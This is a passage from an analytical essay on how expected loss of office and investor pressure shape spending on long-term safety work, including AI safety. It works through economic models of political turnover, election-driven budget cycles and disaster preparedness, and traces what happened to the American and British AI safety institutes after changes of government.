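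The paper also argues that safety findings may not spread, because some safety methods make AI systems more capable and a country or company that shares them may lose its technological advantage. It relies on reasoning and on comparisons with fields such as aviation and nuclear safety, and doesn't measure how much safety research companies keep secret.

Sharing a finding can make research more worthwhile for the company that pays for it, although the usual worry is that others will free-ride. Suppose a finding costs 10, and each of two companies that applies it prevents 6 in harm to itself and 6 to its rival. If the funder keeps the finding secret, it gains only 6 and won't pay. If it shares the finding, its rival's accidents also harm it less, so it gains 12 and would pay if necessary, though it would prefer that its rival paid. But if the finding also improves the rival's product and costs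 the funder 3 in lost sales, the gain falls to 9, which is less than the research costs, so the research doesn't happen.

A test for dangerous behaviour that does nothing for sales may be easier to share than a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful. Companies have commercial reasons to develop the training method anyway, but they also have reasons to keep it from their rivals. Secrecy can stop rivals from benefiting but not successors, because a new chief executive inherits the company's unpublished findings along with its published ones.

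Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that a powerful state might gain enough from safety to pay for it alone, even if everyone else benefited for free. But its government may still refuse if it counts only the benefits to its own supporters and might soon lose office, because those two discounts multiply, as in the example of the four safety projects.

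## When expected turnover raises investment

A leader who expects to lose office can still influence what her successor does. The Swedish left-wing governments described earlier paid off debt before a likely defeat, which left the next government more to spend. Similarly, technology that makes safety work cheaper may lead even a successor who cares less about safety to do more of it. In some models, an incumbent therefore invests more when she is more likely to lose power, even though she also discounts what happens afterwards.

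### Cheaper provision for the next government

*Irreversibility, Complementarity, and the Dynamics of Public Good Provision* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) models two parties, H and L, that both value a public good, though H values it more. The governing party decides how much of the good to provide now and how much to invest in technology that makes it cheaper to provide from the next period on. That party bears all the costs, but both parties enjoy the good.

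If the incumbent spends y on provision and has inherited a technology stock k, the amount of the good is yk. A party that gives the good a weight of α values this amount at α(yk)^b/b. The number b lies between 0 and 1/2, and a higher b means that extra units lose their value more slowly. The incumbent spends until another dollar brings only a dollar of value, which happens at

y = α^(1/(1 − b)) × k^(b/(1 − b))

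Better technology therefore makes her spend more on the good. With b = 1/3, as in all the examples here, doubling the technology raises spending by 41% and almost triples the amount provided.

Suppose both parties have α = 1 and the technology stock is 1. If the incumbent stays in office, an extra unit of technology is worth 1 to her next period. She will also spend more on the good, but she gains nothing from the extra spending because the last dollar she spends is worth only a dollar to her. If the other party takes over, it pays for the extra spending, and the unit is worth 1.5 to her. Chen and colleagues call this the technology effect.

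The resource effect works in the opposite direction. Technology that lasts saves the next incumbent from replacing it, and today's incumbent gets this saving only if she is still in office. If 80% of the extra unit survives, the unit is worth 1.8 to her if she stays in office and 1.5 if she loses, so a greater risk of defeat makes her invest less. If only 20% survives, the unit is worth 1.2 if she stays and still 1.5 if she loses, so a greater risk of defeat makes her invest more.

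### A case with three periods

Chen and colleagues first solve a three-period version without discounting. Nobody invests in the last period, because no later period would benefit. The incumbent in period 2 therefore considers only period 3. The incumbent in period 1 must also consider whether she will leave more technology than her successor wants, and whether her successor could get rid of the surplus.

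For a worked example with invented values, let party H have α = 4 and party L have α = 1. H governs in periods 1 and 3, L governs in period 2, and half the technology becomes obsolete each period. If L can't sell technology, H chooses a stock m in period 1 to maximise

−m + 12√m + 16√(m/2)

The first term is the cost. The second is what H gains from the good that L provides in period 2, and the third is H's net gain in period 3 from the half of the stock that survives. H's best choice is about 136. L would like to leave a stock of only 9 for period 3, but it inherits 68 and cannot reduce it, so it adds nothing.

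If L could sell the surplus for what it cost, L would always leave 9. H's investment would then help it only in period 2, and H would build just 36. L itself would spend 6 on the good in period 2 instead of 11.7.

The table compares this example with two others and with a first incumbent who is sure to stay in office for all three periods, when technology can't be sold.

| Weights of the first incumbent and the other party | Technology lost each period | Stock built if sure to stay | If power alternates and the other party can sell | If power alternates and it can't sell |
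|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 90% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 and 1 | 90% | 79 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 and 1 | 50% | 187 | 36 | 136 |

Losing power raises investment only when the parties agree. When their values differ fourfold, L uses the technology too little to justify investing as much in it. Irreversibility (a successor can't undo the investment) then makes up about two-thirds of the shortfall if half the stock survives, but none of it if 90% is lost. With a 90% loss, only 3.6 of H's 36 units would survive, fewer than the 9 L wants anyway.

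### When turnover raises investment

In the version with no final period, each party has a target stock and invests whenever it inherits less than that. Rearranging the formula that Chen and colleagues give for the target shows that a higher chance of losing office raises the target of party i, whose rival is party j, exactly when

(1 − b)(α_i/α_j)^(b/(1 − b)) < 1 − δ(1 − d)

Here d is the share of technology that becomes obsolete each period. The condition holds when parties can sell surplus technology, and also when they can't but neither would want to. It is easier to meet if technology becomes obsolete quickly, the incumbent discounts heavily, or her rival values the good more than she does.

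How often control can change also matters. In the next table, two parties have equal values, the annual discount factor is δ = 0.9, and a leader who is sure to stay has a target of 100.

| How often control can change | Technology lost | Sure to stay | Even odds | Sure to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 20% a year | 100 | 30 | 18 |
| Every four years | 20% a year | 100 | 112 | 120 |
| Every year | All of it each year | 100 | 156 | 225 |

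When 20% of the technology becomes obsolete each year, turnover cuts investment if control can change every year but raises it slightly if leaders serve four-year terms. After four years, 59% of the technology is obsolete, so a leader who stays saves little by having built it. The second row also assumes that technology takes a full term to become useful.

Even where turnover raises investment, the stock stays far below the planner's level. The planner counts the value to both parties and would build 800 in every row.

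Permanent technology is the worst case, with the strongest resource effect, only if somebody would otherwise have to replace or add to the stock. If technology never becomes obsolete and nobody can sell it, party H builds its target once and neither party invests again. Extra technology then saves nobody any later investment, so only the technology effect remains. Party H invests more when it is likelier to lose, provided that it values the good less than 2.25 times as much as party L does. The same limit applies to H when everything becomes obsolete each period.

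Greater polarization, which in this model means a larger ratio between the parties' values, doesn't always reduce investment. If power changes hands often, the average stock at first falls as polarization increases. Beyond a certain point, party H builds so much that L would rather undo some of it but can't, and the average stock jumps. An earlier version of the paper, *Irreversible Investment in Technology and the Dynamics of Public Good Provision* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023), reports that the stock eventually falls again as polarization increases further, and that higher turnover can leave both parties better off.

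These results depend on the successor spending more in total when the good becomes cheaper. As b approaches zero, her spending stops responding to the price, and a higher risk of losing office never raises investment. The same happens if private companies provide the good and the governing party only invests in technology. If both parties share the costs equally, party H may build more than the planner would, and party L may build nothing when polarization is high.

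### Basic research and slow projects

In *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, Harstad (2015) studies a single policymaker who knows she will be less patient later than she would like to be. His 2020 article on the same subject adds the fear of losing power as another source of time inconsistency. In both, the policymaker can't bind later decisions, but she can make some of them cheaper.

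He measures this motive by how much it raises the value of an investment:

s* = (later value, counting how later decisions respond) / (later value if later decisions stay the same) − 1

A party with even odds of governing and λ = 0.2 gives a benefit next year a weight of 0.54, and the weight falls by 10% with each further year. The party can fund research that lets next year's leader add one unit of protection at no extra cost. That unit prevents harm worth 10 the year after. Next year's leader also gives this benefit a weight of 0.54, so she adds protection until another unit costs her 5.4.

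If she kept the level of protection unchanged, the research would save her 5.4, which is worth 2.9 today. But she uses it to add a unit of protection, which prevents harm worth 4.9 today. So s* is 67%, and the party will pay up to 4.9 for the research instead of 2.9. An equally patient leader who was sure to stay would pay up to 8.1, so the strategic motive offsets only part of the discount.

If private researchers did the work and earned only the 2.9, a government could get the amount it wanted by subsidising 40% of their costs.

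Harstad also considers a chain in which basic research leads to tools, tools to equipment and equipment to the final benefit, with each step making the next one cheaper. For a simple chain of this kind, the measure at a step n periods before the benefit is

s*(n) = δ(n)/δ(1) − 1

where δ(n) is the weight on a benefit n periods away relative to one that is n − 1 periods away. The table applies this to three of the incumbents from the earlier discussion of turnover, with one step a year.

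| Who decides | Last step | One step earlier | Two steps earlier | Three steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with even odds, λ = 0.2 | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Two groups with 80% persistence, λ = 0.2 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Leader who leaves for good, λ = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The party with even odds disagrees with next year's leader only about how much to do next year. The two agree on how to weigh later years against each other, so the party has no extra reason to favour basic research over tools. The more secure party also disagrees with next year's leader about later steps, which gives it a reason to favour basic research, because that research influences all of them. A leader who leaves for good and cares about nothing afterwards doesn't have this reason, because she doesn't want her successors to behave differently.

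For the same reason, Harstad finds that projects with longer delays deserve larger subsidies if discount factors keep rising with distance in time, but not under the simpler present bias in the first row. In the 2020 abstract, Harstad lists slow-maturing technologies and those early in the supply chain among those that deserve more support.

The motive can also be a reason to invest less. Today's government should build more clean technology, because it makes cutting emissions cheaper for later governments, and less drilling equipment, because it makes cuts more expensive. Harstad also concludes that a government should invest somewhat less in sea walls and other adaptation to climate change than their direct benefits would justify, because reducing the damage from warming gives later governments less reason to cut emissions.

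Treaties can also influence successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, find that more countries join a treaty when policymakers are biased towards the present, especially when politics is unstable and polarized.

### The same amount, but a different policy

Expected turnover can change how a government should invest without changing how much investment it wants. *Sticks vs Carrots* (Behmer, 2023) models a green party and a brown party that disagree about how much damage carbon emissions cause. In the model, private firms build wind and solar plants that never wear out and cost nothing to run. Each party can tax carbon and subsidise new plants.

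Suppose a unit of fossil-fuel electricity costs $50 to produce and, in the green party's view, does $15 of damage. A clean unit that replaces it is worth $65 to the green party, whoever governs. Under a green government with a carbon tax, the owner of a wind farm also receives $65 per unit. But the brown party, which sees no damage, would abolish the tax, leaving the owner with $50. If each party is equally likely to govern in later years, investors expect an average of $57.50 for those years, so they build less than the green party wants.

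The green party therefore wants as many wind farms as it would if it were sure to stay in power, but a carbon tax alone is no longer enough to get them built. The party also has to subsidise construction. A higher carbon tax could sometimes bring in the missing investment, but it would cut fossil fuel use today by more than the party wants.

Two effects of turnover cancel out here. Under a brown government, clean plants are worth more to the green party because they replace fossil fuel that it considers too cheap, but worth less because electricity is more plentiful. These effects cancel exactly only if fossil electricity always costs the same to produce. If its cost rises with output, turnover may lead the green party to want more plants or fewer, though it still needs a subsidy.

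Behmer estimates the best subsidy at 5% to 17% of the cost of a new plant. Using American figures, he assumes that one party puts carbon damage at $51 per ton and the other at $1, and that each has an even chance of winning every four years. The inputs he lists give nearly 19% at the upper end. A fuller simulation gives 5% to 13%. If the green party ignored turnover and used only a carbon tax, clean investment would be 34% lower than with its best subsidy, or 29% lower in the central case he charts.

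These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. Across Behmer's checks, the subsidy ranges from 4.3% to 66%, and the highest values come from a damage estimate of $191 per ton. The estimate of how much fossil fuel clean power replaces uses data from Germany and Spain in 2014 and 2015. It relies on hourly changes in the weather, which may be a poor guide to the effect of plants that last for decades.

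Irreversibility matters more than any of these numbers. If a brown government could take a wind farm apart and recover the full cost, the best subsidy would be zero. The brown party also has a reason to subsidise plants, because without a subsidy firms would wait for the larger one they expect from a green government.

### Which AI safety work changes a successor's choices

None of these models is about AI safety, and applying them to it means guessing how a future leader would respond. Suppose a government tests ten AI systems a year at $10 million each, and new tools halve the cost of a test. With b = 1/3, the next government would test about 28 systems and spend $141 million instead of $100 million. The government that paid for the tools would get about 18 extra tests at its successor's expense. But if the successor still tested only ten systems, it would save $50 million for its own priorities,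 and the government that paid for the tools would gain nothing from them after leaving office.

The second outcome is likely if the law fixes the number of tests and the successor wants to run no more than that. The first is more likely if high costs are limiting testing. Nobody has measured how strongly governments or AI companies respond to cheaper safety work.

The table gives a rough classification.

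| Investment | Likely effect on the successor's own effort | Can the successor undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests and tools | Raises it if cheaper tests lead to more testing | No, but they go out of date |
| Trained evaluators | Raises it while they stay | Yes, by moving or dismissing them |
| Secure data centres | Little effect | Only at a high cost |
| Backup systems for hospitals and power grids | May lower it, because accidents do less harm | Only at a high cost |
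| A yearly grant fund | May lower it, because she can cut other safety grants | Yes, by ending it |

Secure data centres are the closest match to Behmer's wind farms because they keep protecting AI models even if the next leader doesn't care about theft. Unlike his wind farms, however, they need maintenance and staff. A government that expects weaker security rules after the next election could subsidise construction now, because companies that expect the same will build too little.

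The value of published tests depends much more on who comes next. They protect nobody unless someone runs them, so they make a difference only if the successor wants at least some testing. In the example with b = 1/3, a chief executive whose successor would care less than 44% as much about safety as she does invests less as her position becomes less secure, even if the tests are useful for only one period. One who expects a more safety-minded successor may instead invest more, because that successor will make better use of the tests.

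Backup systems resemble Harstad's sea walls. They are still worth building, because an accident could happen even if the next government is careful, but the model suggests that a leader who worries about her successors should spend slightly less on them and more on work that makes accidents cheaper to prevent. Other research resembles drilling equipment. A training method that makes models easier to control might also make them much more profitable, so a later chief executive would lose more by delaying a release for safety reasons.

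### When a successor misuses the system

In the models so far, a successor can at worst neglect what she inherits. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Andrew Peterson considers a successor who uses what she inherits for her own ends. In his model, a democratic government adopts AI to help process administrative decisions. To keep these decisions lawful, it sets up standard criteria and an automatic check that passes a proposed action or flags it for review. A later leader who wants to weaken democracy inherits the check.

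Some actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. The new leader can draft one of these, see whether it passes, and revise it until she finds a harmful version that the system doesn't flag. She gets more chances when more decisions go through the system, and she learns more from each attempt when the criteria are more standardised.

In a simplified form of the model, the chance that such a leader succeeds is

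1 − (1 − F)e^(−μ)

where F is the chance that open abuse succeeds, and μ measures how easily she can find harmful actions that pass. Standardisation lowers F because open violations become easier to detect, but it raises μ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that standardisation lowers F from 60% to 10%, quickly at first and then more slowly, while μ rises steadily from 0 to 0.4. The leader's chance of success starts at 60%, falls to about 35% when procedures are two-thirds standardised, and rises to 40% when they are fully standardised. If only a quarter as many decisions went through the system, standardisation would help until procedures were about 90% standardised.

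Peterson distinguishes better records from more predictable approval criteria, which reforms often introduce together. Better records only lower the risk, because they help outsiders challenge abuse, while more predictable criteria raise it by helping insiders. He therefore doesn't conclude that governments should avoid standard procedures. Governments can also limit how many drafts officials may submit, separate the people who run the check from those who act on its results, and make harmful decisions quicker to reverse. But these safeguards take time to build, and a government under pressure to cut costs may expand the system before they are ready. Later democratic governments may then undo only part of the expansion.

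His model covers the use of AI within government, but the same risk could arise if a government built a strong agency to oversee AI companies. An agency that can inspect every advanced model and stop its release could prevent a disaster, but a later government could use the same powers to favour friendly companies or to make models avoid criticising it. The out-of-office weight λ in the earlier formula would then be negative. For example, assume the incumbent has even odds of governing next year and δ = 0.9. If the agency brings her a benefit of 100 when she governs and a harm of 40 when her opponents do, it is worth 27 to her today. It would be worth 45 if her opponents ignored it.

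Irreversibility makes this problem worse. In the models of technology and clean energy, the incumbent gains because her successor can't easily undo her work. An incumbent who fears misuse instead has reason to make an agency's powers expire unless the legislature renews them, but this also makes it easier for an indifferent successor to let the agency close. Published tests give a hostile successor no new powers, but they show developers exactly what their models have to pass.

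## Governments: what voters reward and what successors kept

An elected government may neglect safety work that takes years to show results because it expects to lose office, or because it hopes to be re-elected. Before an election, voters can see a summit, a new law or a payment in their bank account, but not whether a research programme will lower risk five years later.

### Spending that voters can see

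Older theories of election-year policy mostly assumed that voters were short-sighted. Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, explains how the same policies can arise when voters are sensible but poorly informed. Leaders differ in competence, which voters can't observe directly. A competent leader gets more out of the same taxes, so good public services before an election are a sign of competence. But any leader can improve services for a while by neglecting investment, and will look more competent if voters notice the neglect only after the election.

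In an invented example, a competent leader has 120 to divide between visible services and investment, while an ordinary leader gets 100 from the same taxes. With no election to win, the competent leader would put 70 into services and 50 into investment, and the ordinary leader would put in 60 and 40. Moving x from investment to services lowers either leader's payoff by x²/20, and re-election raises it by 20. Voters keep the incumbent only if she convinces them that she is competent.

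Services of 70 can't convince voters that a leader is competent, because the ordinary leader could match that by cutting her investment by 10, which leaves her only 5 worse off. The ordinary leader stops imitating when her loss equals the value of re-election, which happens when services reach 80. The competent leader therefore provides 80, and her investment falls from 50 to 40. The ordinary leader gives up on winning and invests the 40 she prefers. If re-election were worth 45, the competent leader would have to provide 90 and could invest only 30.

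The voters in this example correctly identify the competent leader and keep her, but she has to invest less to prove her competence. A cap of 70 on services would protect her investment, but it would also let the ordinary leader pass for competent. *Reelection or term limits?*, which works within Rogoff's framework, therefore treats elections as a trade-off for citizens.

Signalling competence and discounting the years after office lead to different predictions. If a leader's only concern is to signal competence, she has no reason to do so when she is certain to win, certain to lose or barred from standing again, so in the example she invests the full 50. If she discounts the years after office, she invests least when she is certain to leave.

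A minister who wants to look competent on AI might therefore prefer publishing tests of a famous model over training evaluators. If voters don't judge her on AI at all, she might take money from both and spend it on hospitals.

### Disaster relief and preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. They collected the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties, along with federal disaster spending and the damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. They used spending codes to separate relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They checked whether the president's party gained votes where spending had risen in the three years before an election,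 controlling for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county.

The president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. One extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Federal spending also favored relief over preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 1 cent, or 5 cents including grants to fire departments, which were mostly for responding to terrorism.

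Counties that had supported the president's party also received more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the party's previous vote share. Preparedness money didn't follow this pattern, as one would expect if politicians didn't think it would win votes. But this doesn't prove that voters caused the low spending on preparedness. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that relief had grown partly because critics of earlier disaster responses had focused on failures to help victims.

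Preparedness seems to have been a good investment. A 1% increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so each dollar prevented

(0.00105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

of damage within one cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, though they wear out. Assuming an interest rate of 4% and that defences lose 6% of their value each year, Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar.

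This estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle, though the paper doesn't report this calculation. The estimate is also an average, and the next dollar would buy less if the government had already funded the most urgent projects. Still, even the bottom of the range is more than the dollar spent.

Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending an extra $1 per person on disaster preparedness around the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and left the public about $4 billion better off. If voters had rewarded this spending as they reward relief, it would have gained the president's party about 0.2 percentage points of the vote. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI safety, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to compare places that had prepared with places that had not.

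### Why preparedness wins no votes

Healy and Malhotra's further tests give little support to the explanation that voters won't wait for benefits. About 45% of preparedness money went to projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so voters could hardly credit the wrong president for them, yet these projects won no votes either. The results were also similar whether the analysis covered the three years before an election or only the final year, so voters were not simply forgetting earlier spending.

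These tests don't entirely rule out delay, because a levee built within one presidential term may not face a flood until years later. Healy and Malhotra also found no sign that earlier preparedness spending won votes in places that later suffered heavy damage. But in two of the four elections this test covers, the other party had held the White House when the government spent the money.

The clearest difference was that relief paid directly to people won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

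Safety testing is also a shared good, even when it protects people within weeks. If voters treat AI as they treat natural disasters, a minister would win few votes with either quick tests or a ten-year research programme. She might win more by compensating the victims of an AI-assisted fraud.

A disaster can change what voters want. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would go elsewhere. In New Orleans, interest in flood protection seems to have faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents named levees and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the two surveys asked different questions.

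Slow projects can outlast this kind of attention. After a hurricane in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the New Orleans levees and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck. A serious AI accident might similarly lead to a generous research budget that shrinks before the research is done.

### Governments that paid early

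Some governments do impose costs on voters for benefits decades away. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, identifies three obstacles to doing so and tests his argument on the history of pensions in four countries. Voters give policy limited attention, which makes early costs risky at elections. A policy's long-term effects are hard to predict. Organised interest groups would rather gain at another group's expense than accept a cost now for a later benefit.

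Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, compares how the United States and Britain prepared their pension systems for an ageing population. In 1977 the United States passed its largest peacetime tax increase to that point. It cost more than 0.4% of GDP a year at first and was supposed to make further increases unnecessary until 2029. A second reform in 1983 imposed tax increases and benefit cuts of more than half a percent of GDP through 1989.

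Britain's 1986 reform cut pensions much more deeply, but most of the cuts came later and took full effect only in 2010. Its one real investment, a scheme that let workers move into private pensions, was expected to cost about £1 billion over five years.

Fear of voters and the number of people who can block a reform don't explain this difference well. Margaret Thatcher had a large majority in a highly centralised system, yet her government postponed the pain. American reformers had to get their plans through both houses of Congress, where opponents had many chances to block them. Jacobs argues that a secure position gives politicians freedom to act but doesn't determine how they use it.

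His explanation is that interest groups look further ahead than most voters but first try to shift a long-term problem onto someone else, and accept the cost of solving it when political institutions prevent that. In Britain, the government could protect future workers and employers by leaving most of the losses to future pensioners.

Two main cases, with Canada as a background comparison, can't establish a general rule. Prediction is also hard. In the American case, officials expected the 1983 reform to keep Social Security solvent until 2060, but later projections moved that date to the 2030s.

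If this argument extends to AI, companies would support early safety spending when they expect to pay for accidents themselves, but would have reason to oppose it when they can leave the damage to the public, even if the government is secure.

Finnegan makes a related argument about climate policy in *Delayed Gratification*. Politicians find it harder to impose costs on consumers where political institutions encourage competition, and a new government there can more easily overturn its predecessor's policies if few others can veto the change. Institutions that encourage negotiation help parties agree early, which makes their policies more credible. If this applies to AI, an agreement with the opposition may protect a safety programme better than a secure majority would.

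### How the wish for re-election can help

Elections can also make leaders care more about the future. A leader who may win again could still be in office when a project produces results, and doing her job well may improve her chances. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who see only imperfect signs of a politician's effort. In the model, good politicians always work hard, while opportunists enjoy office but dislike work, so they work only to protect their reputation.

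In a simplified example, office is worth 1 per term to an opportunist and effort costs her 0.2. She has δ = 0.9 per term and a 90% chance of re-election if she works hard. If she always works hard, her career is worth

0.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

Suppose being lazy for a term lowers an incumbent's chance of re-election by 40 percentage points. She would lose about 1.5 in future benefits to save 0.2 now, so she works. She would be lazy if voters could barely tell the difference and her chance fell by less than about 5 points.

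The wish for re-election gives governments a reason to fund long-term work mainly when it shows visible progress before the next election. Published safety tests could win votes if voters cared about them. Early alignment research probably wouldn't, because it produces little that voters can judge within a term.

Kartik and colleagues also study the long run. If effort is easy to make, easy to observe and valuable to patient politicians, there is an equilibrium in which all politicians always work hard. In other equilibria, some politicians still shirk occasionally. Voters may then dismiss an incumbent with a good record because they expect her to relax now that her reputation is safe.

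If incentives are too weak to keep opportunists working, voters replace them until they elect a good politician, whom they retain permanently. This could take many elections, and an AI catastrophe might come first. The model also covers only effort that affects performance immediately, so it doesn't show that elections encourage investment whose benefits arrive under a successor.

The same reasoning applies to civil servants. Kartik and colleagues warn that replacing officials can become a self-fulfilling habit, in which officials stop working for a good reputation because it won't protect their jobs. An AI institute that changed its leadership after every election could have this problem even if its budget stayed the same.

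### What a new American president did with the order and the institute

Even a programme that pleases voters may not survive a change of government. In the late 1990s the US federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was about 1.9 percentage points more favourable in these communities than elsewhere, though other differences between the places could explain this. George W. Bush's administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Observers credited the programme with limiting the earthquake's damage.

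The cancellation is evidence that Bush's officials disagreed with Bill Clinton's, but it doesn't suggest that Clinton's officials had spent less because they expected to be replaced. In fact, Clinton's administration started the programme in his second term, when he couldn't stand again.

The same distinction applies to AI policy. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed the executive order that required AI developers to report their safety tests to the government. The American AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models and develops ways to measure their risks, followed in November. In autumn 2024, the United States announced an international network of such institutes. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

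His administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre continued to test models for security risks.

Biden's executive order on AI was easier to undo than the AI Safety Institute. A president could revoke the order with a signature, and revoking it removed a duty some companies disliked. The institute employed specialists whose tests could be useful to an administration that cared about national security and competition with China. Trump's officials could therefore reject the previous government's approach to AI safety and still want much of the equipment and knowledge it had built up.

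None of this shows that Biden's officials held back spending on the institute before the 2024 election. If they expected defeat, they could have spent less on staff whose work a successor might redirect, or moved faster to make the institute hard to close. Finding out which they did would require the budget requests and hiring plans they made as their view of the election changed.

### How the British institute survived a change of party

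In early 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year. Labour won the general election in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and announced it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus contrasts this with a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation, but acknowledges that some might see the new name as mostly branding.

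Labour also allowed the institute to start new work with slow returns. The alignment grant fund described earlier opened in July 2025, a year after the change of government.

Neither the fund nor the original £100 million shows whether Labour has spent more on AI safety than the Conservatives would have. The £100 million was initial funding for the taskforce, not an annual budget, and some of the grant money came from outside government. A fair comparison would track the institute's own spending and staff each year and separate long-term research from tests of new models.

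The Conservatives started an AI safety institute in 2023, even though they were far behind in the opinion polls for most of that year. This suggests that expected defeat doesn't always prevent long-term spending, but nobody knows whether a more secure Conservative government would have spent £200 million instead. Labour's broad support for the work may have made a change of government less worrying. Sunak also didn't have to wait for all the benefits, because the summit he hosted in November 2023 gave him something to show voters before the election.

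### Reversals without a change of leader

Leaders also change their minds about AI while in office. Kraus describes how France first proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, then about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. In the meantime, ChatGPT had been released and the French AI company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that the costs of complying with the act could kill the company.

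Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the most important American state AI laws in 2024, but by August 2025 he supported a federal moratorium on such laws. The British government has also repeatedly delayed AI legislation, and not every delay came with a change of the party in power.

Kraus considers Trump's return a major cause of the broader move away from AI safety, but he also points to industry lobbying, competition with China and growing evidence that AI is profitable. A second Democratic administration might therefore also have weakened some of Biden's policies. His evidence is mainly laws, speeches and official statements. The G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity doesn't contain the word "safety", but a government can keep funding safety work without using the word.

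China, which has no competitive national elections, is of limited use as a comparison. Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012, so no successor has yet had to decide whether to keep his AI policies. A large safety budget could reflect his secure position, his personal priorities or fear of losing control over information. A small one could result from rivalry with the United States, so it wouldn't prove that secure leaders neglect safety.

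### How to test whether expected defeat matters

The best evidence would come from decisions that governments made before losing power. The table applies several explanations from the models to safety spending with delayed returns before an election.

| Explanation | Leader sure to win | Close race | Leader sure to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| She discounts benefits that arrive after she leaves | Highest spending | Lower | Lowest |
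| She wants to prove her competence to voters | Normal | Lowest | Normal |
| She expects a like-minded successor to make good use of tools that soon go out of date | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| She ignores the risk of losing, but her successor disagrees with her | Normal | Normal | Normal until the successor takes over |

To test whether expecting to lose office changes how a government spends on AI, researchers would need an event that changed an incumbent's chance of winning but didn't otherwise affect that spending, such as a personal scandal. Comparing governments that won with those that lost wouldn't be enough, because a recession can reduce both a government's popularity and its research budget, even if officials never think about who will govern next. Researchers would also have to measure slow research and quick tests separately, since a government could move money between them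 without changing the total.

No published study appears to have done this for AI safety. Pettersson-Lidbom could compare hundreds of Swedish municipalities, but few countries have AI safety institutes, and the first date from 2023. American states could eventually provide a better test if more of them fund this work, because term limits bar some governors from running again while others can.

Government records could provide evidence sooner. If a finance ministry rejected a five-year research programme and wrote that the opposition would probably cancel it, that would be direct evidence that expecting a change of government reduced spending, even if the opposition later lost. If the ministry instead paid for all five years in advance because the government feared defeat, the same expectation would have increased spending before the election.

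## Developers: managers, investors and changes of control

A chief executive usually has to satisfy investors, who can see this quarter's sales far more easily than they can judge whether a research team has made future AI systems safer. Economists have long debated whether this leads managers to neglect investments with delayed returns, though they have mostly considered ordinary publicly traded companies. One answer is that a manager may underinvest even if she is sure to keep her job, because she or her company will soon have shares to sell.

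### Cuts that fool nobody

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains how this can happen even if investors know exactly what managers are doing. In the model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which changes gradually, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors use each year's total to forecast later years.

The manager can raise this year's earnings by cutting investments that investors can't see, such as the time her staff spend looking after clients. These cuts lower next year's earnings. She cuts the least valuable investments first, so each further cut lowers next year's earnings by more than the one before. After announcing this year's results, she sells a fraction q of her shares and keeps the rest.

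To keep the sums simple, suppose she owns the whole company. If she cuts $1 of hidden investment, she collects an extra $1 in dividends. Investors think part of the increase will last, and raise their forecast for every later year by m dollars. With m = 0.5 and an interest rate of r = 10%, an extra $0.50 a year for ever is worth $5, so the company's shares rise in value by $5. If she is selling 5% of them, she gains another $0.25. Let c be next year's loss from the last dollar she cuts, which affects her only through the shares she keeps. She stops cutting when

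1 + qm/r = (1 − q)c/(1 + r)

(Some letters differ from Stein's.) Here c is about 1.45, so she gives up every hidden investment returning less than 45%. The table applies the formula to other invented values.

| Share of her stock she will sell | Return she requires if m = 0.1 | Return she requires if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% | 45% |
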